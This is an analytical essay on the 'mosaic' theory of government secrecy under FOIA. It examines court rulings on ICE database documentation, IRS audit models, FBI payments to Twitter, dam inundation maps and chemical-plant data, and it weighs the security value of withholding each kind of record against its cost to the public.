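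The government has a good reason for part of this rule. An official confirmation can show a foreign service which of several rumours is true, so it may add something even when the story has been widely reported. Confirmation is valuable when the newspapers are vague or contradict one another, but it adds little when a former official has published the document itself. Under a fixed rule that ignores unofficial sources, courts don't have to distinguish these cases, and a record's marginal contribution can look much larger than it is.

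Agencies can also explain their reasons for withholding to a judge in secret, which removes some of the difficulty of describing a mosaic in public. They must first put as much as possible on the public record. The requester's lawyers usually cannot see the secret explanation, so they cannot look for its weak points.

Judges and their assistants have sometimes found such weak points on their own. In 1981 *The Washington Post* asked for records of the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, and the Defense Department withheld material from about 2,000 documents. Perlin writes that the court eventually appointed a special master, an outside expert who examines evidence for a judge, to review a sample. The department then reconsidered and released many of the documents. One contained the text of an Associated Press news story, which neither the department's declarations nor its index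 had mentioned.

The department's 1995 history lists 18 cases, from 1979 onwards, in which a judge or magistrate ruled against the government on classified material at some stage. Appeals courts overturned many of these orders, including the one in *Taylor*. In *Pratt v. Webster*, however, the FBI reviewed information it had been ordered to release and concluded that disclosure would do no harm. In *Donovan v. FBI*, an appeals court upheld a disclosure order because the FBI's affidavit described the documents poorly and was unconvincing about the danger. These rulings show that an agency's initial claim may not reflect careful review, although they do not show that judges can spot every bad mosaic claim.

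### How often the government wins

Perlin tested whether the quality of the government's explanation affects the result in Exemption 1 cases. She collected federal rulings made after President Obama's executive order of December 2009. Her 106 results came from the relevant cases she found outside the D.C. Circuit and a random sample of those within it. She counted some lawsuits more than once because they led to several rulings or involved different sets of records.

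She then scored each declaration from 0 to 3 without looking at the outcome. A declaration scored 0 if it did little more than repeat the executive order's wording. To score 3, it had to describe a concrete harm and explain how releasing the information would cause it. Ten Yale students scored a random selection, and their average for each declaration matched hers.

| Quality of declaration | Rulings | Agency won | Undecided or sent back | Agency lost |
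|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clearly inadequate) | 21 | 16 (76%) | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 26 | 18 (69%) | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 18 | 15 (83%) | 3 | 0 |
| 3 (clearly adequate) | 41 | 35 (85%) | 4 | 2 |

Agencies won 84 of the 106 rulings, or 79 per cent, and lost five outright. Even when their declarations clearly failed the courts' own test, they won about three quarters of the time. Perlin found no statistically significant link between the quality of a declaration and the result, and concluded that most judges simply approve what the government tells them.

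The sample is too small to show that the quality of a declaration makes no difference. Agencies with the best declarations won nine percentage points more often than those with the worst, but with only 21 rulings in the lowest group, the true gap could be zero or well over 20 points. A judge may also have had other reasons to rule for an agency with a poor declaration, such as a record that was obviously dangerous to release. Perlin did not assess whether the rulings were correct, but she objects that judges who accept a stock explanation have no good way of knowing whether they are.

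The study covers all Exemption 1 claims together. Mosaic claims should be affected more than most, because the judge has less to go on apart from the declaration. If a stock phrase is enough to protect a record whose danger a judge can see by reading it, it is probably enough to protect one whose danger depends on other documents. Perlin proposes requiring agencies to report how probable the harm is. For the leave calendar, the officer would then at least have to estimate the commander's chances.

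### What has changed since 2016

Since the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016, an agency has had to reasonably foresee harm before it withholds a record. The D.C. Circuit has applied this rule strictly to agencies' internal deliberations. In *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2021), the court required a focused and concrete explanation of how releasing the particular kind of record would do harm.

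A judge who asked for the same in a mosaic case would not accept a general warning that the information could be combined with other facts. But the new test probably changes less for national-security records than for others. An official must already expect damage before classifying anything, so an agency can argue that a proper classification also meets the test. The test also does not apply to information covered by Exemption 3, the exemption under which the CIA won in *Sims*.

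In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court abolished *Chevron* deference, under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. FOIA already required judges to decide cases afresh, however, and they mostly did so when interpreting the act. *Loper Bright* does not forbid the deference that matters for a mosaic claim, which is to an official's prediction of what an adversary could do with a record. The D.C. Circuit in *Taylor* also deferred to the Army's reading of its own regulation, but a different doctrine governs that, and the Supreme Court had already narrowed it in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019).

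Ryan Mulvey makes a similar distinction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Restoring Judicial Review Under the Freedom of Information Act*, published in September 2026. He argues that the problem in FOIA cases is "functional deference" rather than formal deference. Judges have too many cases and too little information, and they often rely on agency declarations that nobody has seriously challenged. He wants Congress to clarify the statute and reform how these lawsuits work, and has elsewhere proposed a special court for them.

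A special court would weaken the argument from expertise. Its judges would read hundreds of declarations and could learn to recognise stock phrases. They could also remember what an agency had already released on a subject, which a judge who sees one such case a year cannot easily know. But judges who deal with the same agencies every week might come to see secrecy as those agencies do.

Kevin Bell is more pessimistic. In *FOIA Deserves Sincerity, Not More Bullshit*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in October 2026, he argues that leaving the act to the agencies has a basic weakness, because even conscientious officials are devoted to their agency's mission and its lawyers are trained to protect its interests, which rarely include disclosing its secrets. He also quotes the White House budget office as saying that it would rather hire immigration officers than people to process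 requests.

Bell's point about conscientious officials exposes a gap in the courts' test. Judges look for signs of bad faith and almost never find them. The Justice Department's 2004 guide identified only one Exemption 1 decision that had found any, and the judges who issued that decision later withdrew it. But an official can sincerely overestimate what a harmless record would add to an adversary's knowledge, and looking for bad faith will not catch that mistake. To find it, a judge would have to ask, as the Third Circuit did about the *Technical Abstract Bulletin*, how much of the information was already in the library.

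## Court tests of the claim for police and computer-system records

In 2019 the FBI lost an appeal over a request for records of what it thought about mosaic theory and how it might use the theory in FOIA cases. The request came from Ryan Shapiro, a historian who had sent the bureau hundreds of FOIA requests. He had reason to ask, because the bureau had argued in another lawsuit that his many requests about animal-rights activists could together expose its investigations.

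According to Justia's *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019), the D.C. Circuit reversed a ruling for the FBI because the bureau had not adequately explained its decisions. The FBI did not explain how its staff concluded that certain files they had first listed as relevant were not, or how it knew that some files no longer existed. It also gave no clear account of the files whose numbers it had blacked out. The court did not base its reversal on any flaw in mosaic theory.

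Judges have tested the mosaic argument more directly in disputes over police files and government databases. These records are rarely classified, so agencies cannot rely on the deference judges give to declarations about classified material, and they usually invoke the law-enforcement exemption instead.

### Interference and circumvention

Two rulings from early 2026, one for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and one against it, differ on how precisely an agency must identify the enforcement proceedings at risk under Exemption 7(A).

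In the case the IRS won, a lawyer who represents taxpayers had requested the agency's instructions to staff who examine claims for the Employee Retention Credit, a pandemic tax credit for employers. Bloomberg Tax's *U.S. District Court Upholds IRS Use of FOIA Exemptions to Protect Guidance* (2026) reports that a federal court in Alabama let the IRS withhold the instructions because they could reveal its strategy in pending examinations and refund lawsuits. The IRS did not have to name a particular investigation. Two months later, in *Schiff v. IRS*, a judge in Washington rejected the agency's claim for withholding records about a press conference held by an alliance of tax authorities. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) reports that the IRS had failed to specify which investigation or proceeding disclosure would disrupt.

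These rulings can be reconciled. An employer with a pending claim could use the instructions to prepare for the examiner's questions, so it is clear which proceedings are at risk even if nobody names them. The risk from releasing the instructions is also direct. It is much less clear which case releasing papers about a press conference would harm.

Under Exemption 7(E), the agency has to show a risk that people will use the record to get around the law. In *Long v. Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called this a "relatively low bar". The agency has to "demonstrate logically" how release might create the risk, but need not prove that the risk is certain. The Eighth Circuit, an appeals court in the Midwest, requires an actual expectation of harm. In *Leopold v. CIA* (March 2026), a judge in Washington declined to adopt that stricter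 test, though FOIA Advisor notes that the CIA would have passed it.

Agencies can meet the lower standard even when a judge is unhappy with their explanation. In another case that month, the judge complained that the Department of Justice had still not addressed the exemption's wording or "basic line-drawing questions". The judge nevertheless let the department withhold some details of prisoner transport, including how deputies communicate on the way. Someone planning an escape could easily use such details.

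### The immigration databases

Susan Long and David Burnham ran the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse, a research centre that collects government data. They sent seven requests to two immigration agencies between October 2010 and February 2013, as Judge Amit Mehta recounted in *Long v. Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2015). The two requests that took longest to resolve were for the technical documentation of two databases at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

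The larger database, the Enforcement Integrated Database, is the main store of records on people whom immigration officers investigate, arrest, detain and deport. The smaller one holds a subset of this information, which staff use mostly for reports. Long and Burnham wanted to know the names of the tables and fields, the meanings of the codes, the software in use, and the schemas, which show how the tables connect. From these they would learn what ICE records, and therefore what they could ask for, but not what had happened to any particular immigrant.

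ICE released 97 redacted pages about the smaller database and withheld everything else under Exemption 7(E). Long and Burnham sued in 2014. Public Citizen's *Long v. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (2014)* gives their lawyers' argument that a database's structure does not reveal any technique, procedure or guideline for investigations. Mehta disagreed in his first ruling, in December 2015, and accepted that a cyberattack was the kind of danger the exemption covers. But he was "left unconvinced" that releasing the documentation would make an attack more likely. ICE had shown premise 3 of the mosaic argument, that the damage would be real, but not premise 4, that secrecy would help prevent it.

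ICE supplied more evidence, and in 2017 Mehta found that the question was still open. He therefore held a hearing in May 2018 at which lawyers could question witnesses, a step most FOIA cases never reach.

Tadgh Smith, an ICE official who knew the databases well, gave the testimony that mattered most in the later rulings. He thought the danger came from information about how ICE organises its data. But he also acknowledged that plain-English descriptions of some fields posed no threat, and that ICE regularly released such descriptions to reduce the risk from revealing the fields' technical names.

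After the hearing, Mehta ruled in 2020 that ICE could withhold the schemas. He found that the complete documentation would give criminals a "thieves' map", which a hacker could use to mount a more targeted and effective attack that ICE would be less likely to notice. But not all the names and codes seemed dangerous, so he told ICE to review them again and release whatever it safely could.

### What the map would show

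The danger comes from the fields that link tables. One table in the larger database, called "Attorney", lists each lawyer's name, firm and ID. Another, called "Case", identifies the lawyer in each case only by that ID, so a user has to look up the ID in "Attorney" to find the name. Database designers call the ID a primary key in the table that defines it and a foreign key in any table that refers to it. Anyone who knows all the keys can trace how information in one part of the database relates to information in another.

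Smith said this knowledge would help an attacker find the most vulnerable entry points, disguise an intrusion as normal activity, and then change or delete sensitive records. Other withheld details showed how ICE's databases exchange information with systems at other agencies, such as the FBI and the State Department, so an attack might spread to those systems.

This account is believable, but much of the documentation's benefit to a hacker comes after the break-in. An intruder with enough access can usually get a list of tables from the database itself, so the documentation may add little to what the intruder could eventually learn. It would save time and searching, though, and searching may give an intruder away. ICE's case for secrecy therefore depends mainly on making intruders slower and easier to detect, which can matter a great deal to an organisation trying to stop an attack in progress.

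### The ruling of December 2025

ICE said it had reviewed the names and codes line by line. It released some and asked Mehta to approve the remaining redactions. In his opinion of 2 December 2025, he approved some and rejected others, noting that ICE had failed for the fourth time to justify some of its withholding.

| What ICE withheld | Evidence about the risk | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and data types of keys | Smith explained that they show where linked information comes from, and the requesters offered no contrary evidence | ICE may withhold |
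| Plain-English names of keys, such as "Attorney ID" | Smith had testified that ICE releases plain-English names to reduce risk, and ICE seemed to have released some of these in 2023 | ICE must release |
| Names of fields containing codes that separate tables explain | Smith had testified that at least one was not a linking field, and ICE had redacted them inconsistently | ICE must release |
| Connections to other agencies' active databases | The public knew that ICE used some of these databases but not how it connected to them | ICE may withhold |
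| References to databases no longer in use | ICE did not explain how they could help an attacker | ICE must release |

Mehta could reach these conclusions without being an expert on hacking, by comparing ICE's claims with what Smith had said under oath and what ICE had done elsewhere. For example, ICE's redactions were inconsistent. It had hidden true keys both in the table that defined them and in the tables that referred to them. It claimed that certain codes were keys too, but had hidden them in only one of the two places. Leaving the codes visible in the other place made little sense if revealing them was dangerous.

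Some of the redactions were hard to defend on any theory, because the hidden details would have given an attacker almost no additional help. ICE seemed to have removed the letters "EID", which stand for the larger database, from names in the smaller one, although the public already knew that the smaller database's contents came from the larger one. It had also apparently blacked out the initials of an immigration agency that no longer exists, the web addresses of federal courts, and details in a table of former field office directors' dates of service.

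ICE often refused to confirm or deny what lay under a redaction, saying the answer was itself sensitive. Mosaic claims have long had this problem, because an official cannot explain how the pieces fit together without helping someone assemble them. Mehta pointed out that ICE could have given him the sensitive evidence in private but had chosen not to.

The requesters compared the redacted documents with records ICE had released at other times and worked out what some of the missing words probably were. They concluded that ICE had removed "EARM", the name of part of the larger database, from one column. Mehta thought this conclusion supported ICE, because the name would show which part of the system had created each code.

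The requesters' success is evidence that people will combine separate releases to recover what an agency has hidden, as premises 1 and 2 require. It also weakens ICE's case on premise 4, because a hacker could make the same comparison. The redaction may still have had some value, since ICE never confirmed that the requesters were right.

ICE won where neither side had good evidence. The requesters said certain withheld field names had nothing to do with linking tables, but they offered little to support this, and Mehta accepted Smith's statement that the names revealed internal and external codes and systems. He also refused to assume that an old database was no longer in use. The requesters did best when they pointed to a specific contradiction, which is hard to do without years of experience with an agency's records.

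Even where ICE lost, it kept the information secret for years. Mehta ruled fifteen years after the first of the seven requests, and the databases had changed by then. Long and her organisation had already sued again for up-to-date versions of the same documentation, in a case described in Public Citizen's *Long v. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (2022)*. FOIA Advisor reports that in March 2026 the court denied both sides' requests for judgment in that case. The court accepted that ICE could search a central repository of technical documents instead of the databases themselves, but found that the agency had not explained why it was withholding technical information.

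### Chicago's parking tickets

The Illinois Supreme Court reached a very different result in a case about database structure. Matt Chapman, who analyses public data, had asked Chicago's Department of Finance for the tables and columns in its parking ticket system. The trial judge heard from security experts on both sides and ordered the city to release the information because the city had not proved that disclosure would endanger the system, and an appeals court agreed.

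In *Chapman v. Chicago Department of Finance* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court reversed those rulings. The state's freedom of information law exempts several kinds of technical record, including "file layouts", as well as any other information that would jeopardise a system's security if disclosed. The court read the security condition as applying only to this last category. It held that the structure Chapman requested was a file layout, so the city could withhold it without showing that disclosure would jeopardise security.

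The federal exemption in *Long* contains no such list, so the two cases were decided on different questions. Applying a fixed rule costs less than litigating for more than a decade, and officials don't have to explain a weakness in public. A legislature may reasonably decide that publishing the structure of government databases is usually not worth the risk. But the Illinois rule made the expert evidence that had persuaded the trial judge irrelevant. Under the same rule, ICE could probably have kept most of its database documentation secret without anyone checking whether a hacker would find it useful.

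### What the FBI paid Twitter

Judicial Watch, a conservative group that often sues for government records, wanted to know how much the FBI had paid Twitter for handling its legal demands for information. The FBI redacted the quarterly totals from 2016 to 2023. As Mulvey reported in *Court opinions issued Feb. 4, 2026* (2026), a judge in Washington upheld the redactions under Exemption 7(E). The public already knew that the FBI made such demands, but the judge accepted that the payments would reveal how often it did so and which platforms it prioritised.

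The claim about frequency depends on inferring the number of demands from the amount paid. If the FBI paid $50,000 in one quarter and Twitter charged $100 for each demand, the FBI made 500 demands. If the charge could be anywhere from $50 to $500, the same payment could cover as few as 100 demands or as many as 1,000. Without knowing something about Twitter's charges, a reader could get only a rough idea of the number, though a sharp rise in payments from one quarter to the next could still be revealing.

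The claim about priorities is a true mosaic claim, because a payment to Twitter shows whether the FBI prefers Twitter to other platforms only if the reader also knows what the FBI paid those platforms, or has some other measure of how often it uses them. This would be a good reason to worry about releasing comparable figures for every company, but it is a weaker reason to withhold Twitter's alone.

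It is also unclear how much a criminal would gain from the answer. Someone who learned that the FBI made many demands to Twitter might move to another service, but a cautious criminal could do that after learning that the FBI made any at all. The figures for 2016 were almost ten years old when the judge ruled. In *Gerstein*, the 2005 case about delayed-notice search warrants, another judge had rejected a mosaic argument against revealing how often prosecutors used a known technique.

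The Twitter ruling is poor evidence that the danger was real, because the judge deferred to the FBI's assessment and Judicial Watch conceded that disclosure would cause foreseeable harm. Neither seems to have given the FBI's prediction the kind of scrutiny that ICE faced.

Six days later, the judge in *Foster v. Drug Enforcement Administration* ordered the release of security-camera footage of a pain clinic's car park, which the government wanted to withhold. *Court Opinions (2026)* (Blutstein and Mulvey, 2026) reports that the judge first watched the footage in private. This allowed the judge to check the agency's inference directly, whereas reading a payment total in private would have told a judge much less. The footage was more than fifteen years old, and the agency's own surveillance equipment had not recorded it, so it could not show how investigators conduct surveillance or choose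 their targets.

### The IRS's data cards

Tax Analysts, a publisher of tax news, has tried to find out how the IRS uses algorithms to choose which taxpayers to audit. Its publication Tax Notes (2024) reports that Tax Analysts asked for the data used to train and test algorithms for several audit campaigns. Some were aimed at high-income people who file no return, and others at partners who claim losses larger than their basis, which is roughly their investment for tax purposes. The IRS refused under Exemption 7(E). Tax Analysts appealed within the agency and asked for redacted documents instead.

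A lawsuit filed against the IRS in May 2025 came to concern "data cards" that describe the agency's AI models. The Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview* records that the IRS claimed Exemption 7(E) for much of the information in them. On 14 October 2026, Judge Cooper partly granted and partly denied the agency's request for judgment.

A data card can contain facts that pose very different risks. Suppose a model selects a partner's return whenever the claimed losses exceed the partner's basis by more than 20 per cent. Disclosing that cutoff would directly help a tax evader, who could keep the excess to 19 per cent and avoid selection. The name of the office that maintains the model, or the date of its last test, would not help in the same way. To withhold those facts, the IRS would have to explain what other information would make them useful to an evader.

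The agency has a much better mosaic argument for withholding training data. Suppose the data includes a return that went over the limit by 27 per cent and was marked for audit. That alone shows only that the cutoff is no higher than 27. If other returns at 18 and 19 per cent were not marked but one at 21 was, the cutoff must be between 19 and 21. Each example narrows the range a little, and someone with thousands of them could build a fairly good copy of a more complicated model. The IRS could test this danger by giving its own analysts a sample of the data and seeing how well they could predict which returns the model would select.

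FedScoop reports that Customs and Border Protection, which runs US border checks, released documents describing two of its AI models but redacted almost everything in them, citing the exemption for law-enforcement techniques. For one model, the agency withheld the indicators used to check passports, which would be useful to a forger. For the other, it withheld even the intended use, which makes it very hard for outsiders to judge whether the other redactions are necessary.

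## Infrastructure data: is the danger in the record or the collection?

Anyone can see a power station, a dam or the tanks of a chemical plant from the street, unlike the structure of an ICE database. An agency that withholds data about such places therefore has to explain what an attacker could learn from its records that he couldn't learn by looking at the site. It usually argues that a map or searchable list would help an attacker compare many sites and find the one where an attack would do the most harm.

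### Sean Gorman's map

Sean Gorman was a doctoral student at George Mason University in Virginia when *The Washington Post* made his dissertation famous in July 2003. In the *Post* story, Blumenfeld (2003) reported that Gorman had mapped every business and industrial sector in the American economy and the fibre-optic network connecting them. He could click on a bank in Manhattan and see whose communication lines ran into it. He also used mathematical formulas to search for critical links, asking where he would attack if he were Osama bin Laden.

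The *Post* reported that all of Gorman's material was publicly available on the internet, but a month later George Mason University (2003) said that he and his adviser, Laurie Schintler, had also bought data from firms. The map therefore does not show what someone could achieve with a search engine alone, although a foreign government could easily have bought data too.

Richard Clarke, until recently the White House's cyberterrorism chief, said Gorman should hand in the dissertation and get his grade, and then he and his professor should both burn it. Officials who saw the work wanted to classify it. At a meeting of technology chiefs from large financial companies, Gorman and Schintler clicked on a single cable running into a Manhattan office and brought up the names of 25 telecommunications providers. The executives suggested not letting the two researchers leave the building with their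 laptop. The university made them work in a locked room and insisted that the *Post* not print their results.

The executives' alarm is good evidence for premise 1 of the mosaic argument, that the facts together reveal something new. A bank that buys lines from several providers may think it has backups, even though one cut could sever them all. The head of the executives' technology group said they were amazed at how much their systems depended on one another. The map helped these potential victims immediately, because seeing it led them to plan a rehearsal that summer for a combined computer and bomb attack.

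Such a map would also have had everyday uses. Adam Kujawski wanted one to find out which companies he could ask for quotes, as he wrote in a message that Mauch (2003) included in *Backbone Infrastructure and Secrecy*, a post to a network operators' mailing list.

According to Rappaport's *On the Map*, the dispute ended when Gorman assured the Department of Homeland Security that he could publish the dissertation and put the more sensitive information in a separate report. He received his doctorate in 2004 and later founded a mapping company with two professors. Homeland Security became one of the company's main clients.

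Gorman's map was more than a bare compilation by Quist's test, because his calculations identified the links that mattered. Withholding those results protected the part of the work that was hardest to repeat, but did not make it impossible to repeat. The sources were still available, and Schintler said the researchers cared more about the mathematical models than the data. A capable reader who learned the models from the dissertation could presumably have applied them to the same cables.

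### RAND's survey of federal maps

After the attacks of September 2001, federal agencies hurriedly removed maps and other geographic data from their websites. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies maps and imagery to the armed forces, asked the research organisation RAND how much such data could help an attacker. In *Mapping the Risks* (2004), RAND proposed three tests:

- Usefulness: would the information help someone choose a target or plan an attack?
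- Uniqueness: is the information hard to get from other sources, including a visit to the site?
- Social cost: would the gain in security outweigh the loss to people who use the information legitimately?

RAND's uniqueness test is close to a test of a fact's marginal contribution. The researchers searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programmes, offices and initiatives that published geographic information. From these they picked 629 datasets that seemed most likely to be sensitive and applied the first two tests to them.

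| Result | Datasets | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Seemed relevant to RAND's mapping specialists at first glance | 493 | 78.4% |
| Potentially useful, according to its targeting specialists | 36 | 5.7% |
| Potentially useful and hard to find elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |
| Essential to an attack | 0 | 0% |

The count fell from 493 datasets to 36 because the mapping specialists looked for information about important sites, while the targeting specialists asked what an attacker would do with it. An official who reviews records for security with no particular attack in mind is likely to repeat the mapping specialists' mistake and flag too many. The figure of 36 also depends on the threshold for risk, since the targeting specialists thought another 205 datasets had a small chance of adding to an attacker's general knowledge.

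The Houchin oil platform off California shows why so few datasets passed the uniqueness test. A federal website gave its location, but so did nautical charts, because boats must avoid it. A scuba magazine described the diving conditions around it, and an episode of *The X-Files* filmed there showed several parts of its interior. RAND thought some of these sources might be more useful to an attacker than the federal website.

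RAND generally found plenty of public information for choosing and locating a target but little for planning an assault, which requires details such as internal layouts and guards' routines. It made an exception for information that reveals a little-known weakness of the kind Gorman had been looking for, such as a choke point in a power grid or telecommunications network.

RAND could not quantify the social cost, because hardly anyone had measured the value of public access. It found that agencies had withdrawn or restricted 39 datasets since the attacks. These included the four that passed the first two tests, although passwords kept the researchers from examining two of them. None of the other 35 ranked above low significance. Removing them may have been prudent in the autumn of 2001, but RAND thought the agencies should reconsider.

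The study is weaker evidence against the mosaic argument than its numbers suggest, because it judged the datasets one at a time and did not cover sensitive information that someone might create by combining several sources. The title of RAND's press release, *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004), also makes a stronger claim than the study, which said it could not rule out that federal data gave attackers some special benefit.

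RAND had some evidence about combined data, because 13 of the 36 potentially useful datasets were tools for analysing and comparing sites. Such a tool could help an attacker choose a better target. But RAND thought that simple analysis of other sources could reproduce most of these tools, and that attackers tend to settle for a target that is good enough.

### Worst-case accidents at chemical plants

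About 12,000 American facilities hold enough of certain toxic or flammable chemicals that they must file a risk management plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The plan includes an offsite consequence analysis, which estimates how far beyond the site the harm from an accident could spread, including in the worst case. Both nearby residents and saboteurs have reason to want this estimate.

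Congress compromised in 1999 with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act. Under the act and the rule that followed, anyone may read paper copies of the analyses for a limited number of facilities in federal reading rooms, but the government does not put the national collection online, where people could search it. The compromise therefore restricts access to the collection more than access to any single analysis.

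The act restricts only these analyses. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) explains how the agency has repeatedly changed its mind about the rest of the information:

- In 2017 EPA required facilities to give chemical hazard information to anyone who asked, within 45 days.
- In 2019 it repealed that requirement. It cited a Justice Department assessment from 2000, which found that assembling otherwise public data helps criminals pick targets.
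- In 2024 it restored the requirement for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a facility. It also put most of the information online in a searchable public data tool.

In 2019 EPA made a mosaic argument about individual plants, saying that consolidated information might give a fuller picture of a facility's weaknesses than scattered records would. In 2024 it responded with evidence about premise 2, whether anyone would use that picture. It cited two studies that found no contribution from public information to deliberate crimes, and it said that the industries now under the programme had suffered no intentional incidents since the 1970s. That record is reassuring about ordinary hazard information but less informative about the worst-case analyses, because the restrictions on them may be part of the reason nobody has used them.

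Accidents are much more common. In *Trump Administration Moves to Redo Chemical Disasters Safety Protections*, Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the restrictions, counts 90 deaths and more than 19,000 people injured or in need of medical attention from 2004 to 2020. Gross (2026) reports in *Chemical Accidents Are on the Rise as Trump Proposes Weakening Regulations* that releases that hurt or killed people have risen by nearly 50 per cent in recent years. These figures show that residents have a safety reason to want the information, though they do not prove that publishing plans prevents accidents.

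EPA took the data tool offline on a Friday evening in April 2025, according to The Lever's *The Government's Chemical Disaster Tracking Tool Just Went Dark* (2025). The American Chemistry Council and other industry groups had asked for its removal on security grounds, according to EHN's *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure*. But the 1999 compromise had left the information EPA removed public. The tool had never included the worst-case analyses or any ranking based on them, as the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters (2025) pointed out when it asked EPA to restore the tool.

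The removal probably did little to stop a determined attacker. EDGI, a group that monitors environmental data, collected plans in late 2024 and offers searchable copies on its website, *Risk Management Plans*. The coalition added a map of the facilities to its accident tracker. According to Environmental Protection Network's *Public Resource*, the map shows how close the facilities are to schools and hospitals. That may be more revealing to somebody choosing a target than what EPA took down.

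In February 2026 EPA proposed ending the requirement that facilities answer residents' requests. Under the proposal, the data tool would give chemical names, safety sheets, accident histories and emergency information, but it would have no map, and users could search only by county or facility name. The OMB regulatory agenda lists the rule as a proposal. In April 2026 EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information* listed the data tool, the reading rooms and freedom of information requests among the public's options.

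EPA says that people who want more information can ask their local emergency planning committee, but whether they can reach an active one depends on where they live. In a 2023 survey, 2,554 of these committees were active, while about 1,236 were inactive or of unknown status.

### The closure of HIFLD Open

The Department of Homeland Security ran a much broader collection called Homeland Infrastructure Foundation-Level Data, or HIFLD. Its public portal, HIFLD Open, gathered dozens of federal agencies' maps of hospitals, power plants, ports, schools and other sites. DHS's *Homeland Infrastructure Foundation-Level Data* advertised more than 400 public datasets and a restricted collection, HIFLD Secure, for approved users who sign an agreement.

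The department closed the public portal on 26 August 2025, according to Project Geospatial's *The Rise, Power, and Uncertain Future of America's Open Infrastructure Data*. The department does not appear to have published a detailed explanation, so it is unclear whether security was a reason. A mosaic argument would still be awkward, because *Federal GIS Data Saved and Archived* notes that much of the content remains available from the agencies that produced it and is merely harder to find and gather.

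Users objected to losing the collection even where they could still get the parts. In NAPSG Foundation's 2025 webinar on the closure, *Navigating the HIFLD Transition*, emergency responders said they had used it to check their own data, coordinate with neighbouring jurisdictions, and find dialysis centres, group homes and supply depots. New Orleans had used it to plan for large public events as well as emergencies. Public Environmental Data Partners' *Beyond Preservation* criticises the closure for weakening a common picture that many organisations relied on. Two fire departments working from different lists of hospitals, for example, may not notice the discrepancy until an evacuation.

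Outsiders have saved the old data. Public Environmental Data Partners' *HIFLD Next* offers more than 400 layers, and the Data Rescue Project's *HIFLD Open Archive Available on Data Lumos* announced a complete copy of the final version. But the Data Rescue Project expects its copy to be useful for only a couple of years, and then mainly of historical interest.

An attacker can tolerate old data better than a planner can. Power plants and bridges rarely change location, and an attacker can check that one is still there. A planner needs to know about every dialysis centre that has opened or closed since the last update. Ending a public collection after years of open access therefore leaves attackers with most of what they might want, while the data becomes less useful to emergency services every month.

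### Blast maps and flood maps in court

Some infrastructure records reveal what would happen if a site failed, which people can't learn by looking at the site from outside. Glen Scott Milner, who lives in the Puget Sound area of Washington State, asked the Navy for safety information about the munitions stored on Indian Island. Courthouse News reports that the Navy withheld 81 of about 1,000 files. Some of the withheld files were maps showing how far an explosion would reach. Milner had already bought part of a restricted Navy manual online.

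In *Milner v. Department of the Navy*, the Navy relied on FOIA's Exemption 2, which covers internal personnel rules and practices, to withhold maps of explosions. Lower courts had stretched the exemption to cover other internal records, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court feared that the maps would, in words quoted by the ABA Journal, "point out the best targets". The Supreme Court ruled for Milner by eight votes to one in March 2011. Justice Kagan wrote that the maps had nothing to do with personnel rules. She accepted that the Navy had a strong security interest but said it could use other exemptions, such as those for classified documents and law-enforcement records.

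The ruling did not settle whether the maps were dangerous. RCFP, a press-freedom organisation, reports that the Navy then invoked Exemption 7(F), which covers law-enforcement records whose release could endanger someone's life. In December 2011 Congress passed a law that lets the Defense Department withhold "critical infrastructure security information". Milner's victory therefore narrowed one exemption but did not give the public a lasting right to such maps.

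Another agency took the same approach with more success. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a non-profit group, wanted to publicise what it considered poor management of the Amistad and Falcon dams on the Rio Grande. The American agency that helps run the dams released many records but withheld inundation maps and parts of the dams' emergency plans. According to Midpage's *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. United States Section*, the maps showed which areas would flood if a dam failed, how many people lived there and when the water would arrive. The agency first claimed Exemption 2, then switched to the law-enforcement exemption after *Milner*.

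The D.C. Circuit (2014) allowed the agency to withhold the emergency plans under Exemption 7(E) and the maps under 7(F). Judge Kavanaugh's opinion for the court cited an intelligence alert about an alleged plot by drug traffickers to blow up Falcon Dam. He said this evidence confirmed "what common sense suggests", that releasing the maps could endanger lives (quoted in Courthouse News).

The alert is better evidence than most agencies have, because it concerns a particular dam and a plausible attacker. It supports premises 2 and 3, but it does not show what the maps would add. The traffickers had allegedly formed their plan without the maps. They had also warned some local residents to leave, which suggests they already had a rough idea of where the water would go.

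The harm from secrecy was unusually clear, because people who live below a weak dam need to know how soon the water would arrive. PEER objected that the agency was withholding more than 75 inundation maps even though outside reviews had found both dams in "urgent" need of repair. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Appeals Court Radically Expands FOIA Safety Exemption* criticised the ruling as a large extension of the law. A trial judge in Utah had earlier let another agency withhold similar maps for Glen Canyon Dam, but nobody appealed, so that decision carried little weight elsewhere.

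### Who pays for each restriction

An agency can reduce the risk from a collection without withholding every record in it. It can limit how many records people see at once, or publish the records and withhold only the analysis that ranks targets. These choices affect attackers and legitimate users differently.

| Restriction | Attacker | Residents | Emergency planners | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
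| Hide the record | Loses little if the site is visible, more if the record reveals a hidden weakness | Lose facts about their own area | Lose the record unless they have secure access | Lose the data |
| Limit bulk access | Can still study one site, but comparing many takes longer | Must travel or make a narrow search | Lose the regional view unless they have secure access | Cannot easily compare sites |
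| Hide only the ranking | Must repeat the analysis | Keep local facts, but cannot see which site is worst | Lose little if officials share the ranking | Keep the data, but must repeat the analysis |

Withholding a record makes most sense when it contains the scarce information that RAND identified, such as a plant's internal layout or a guard's schedule. This information is often dangerous on its own, so the case for withholding it doesn't depend on mosaic theory.

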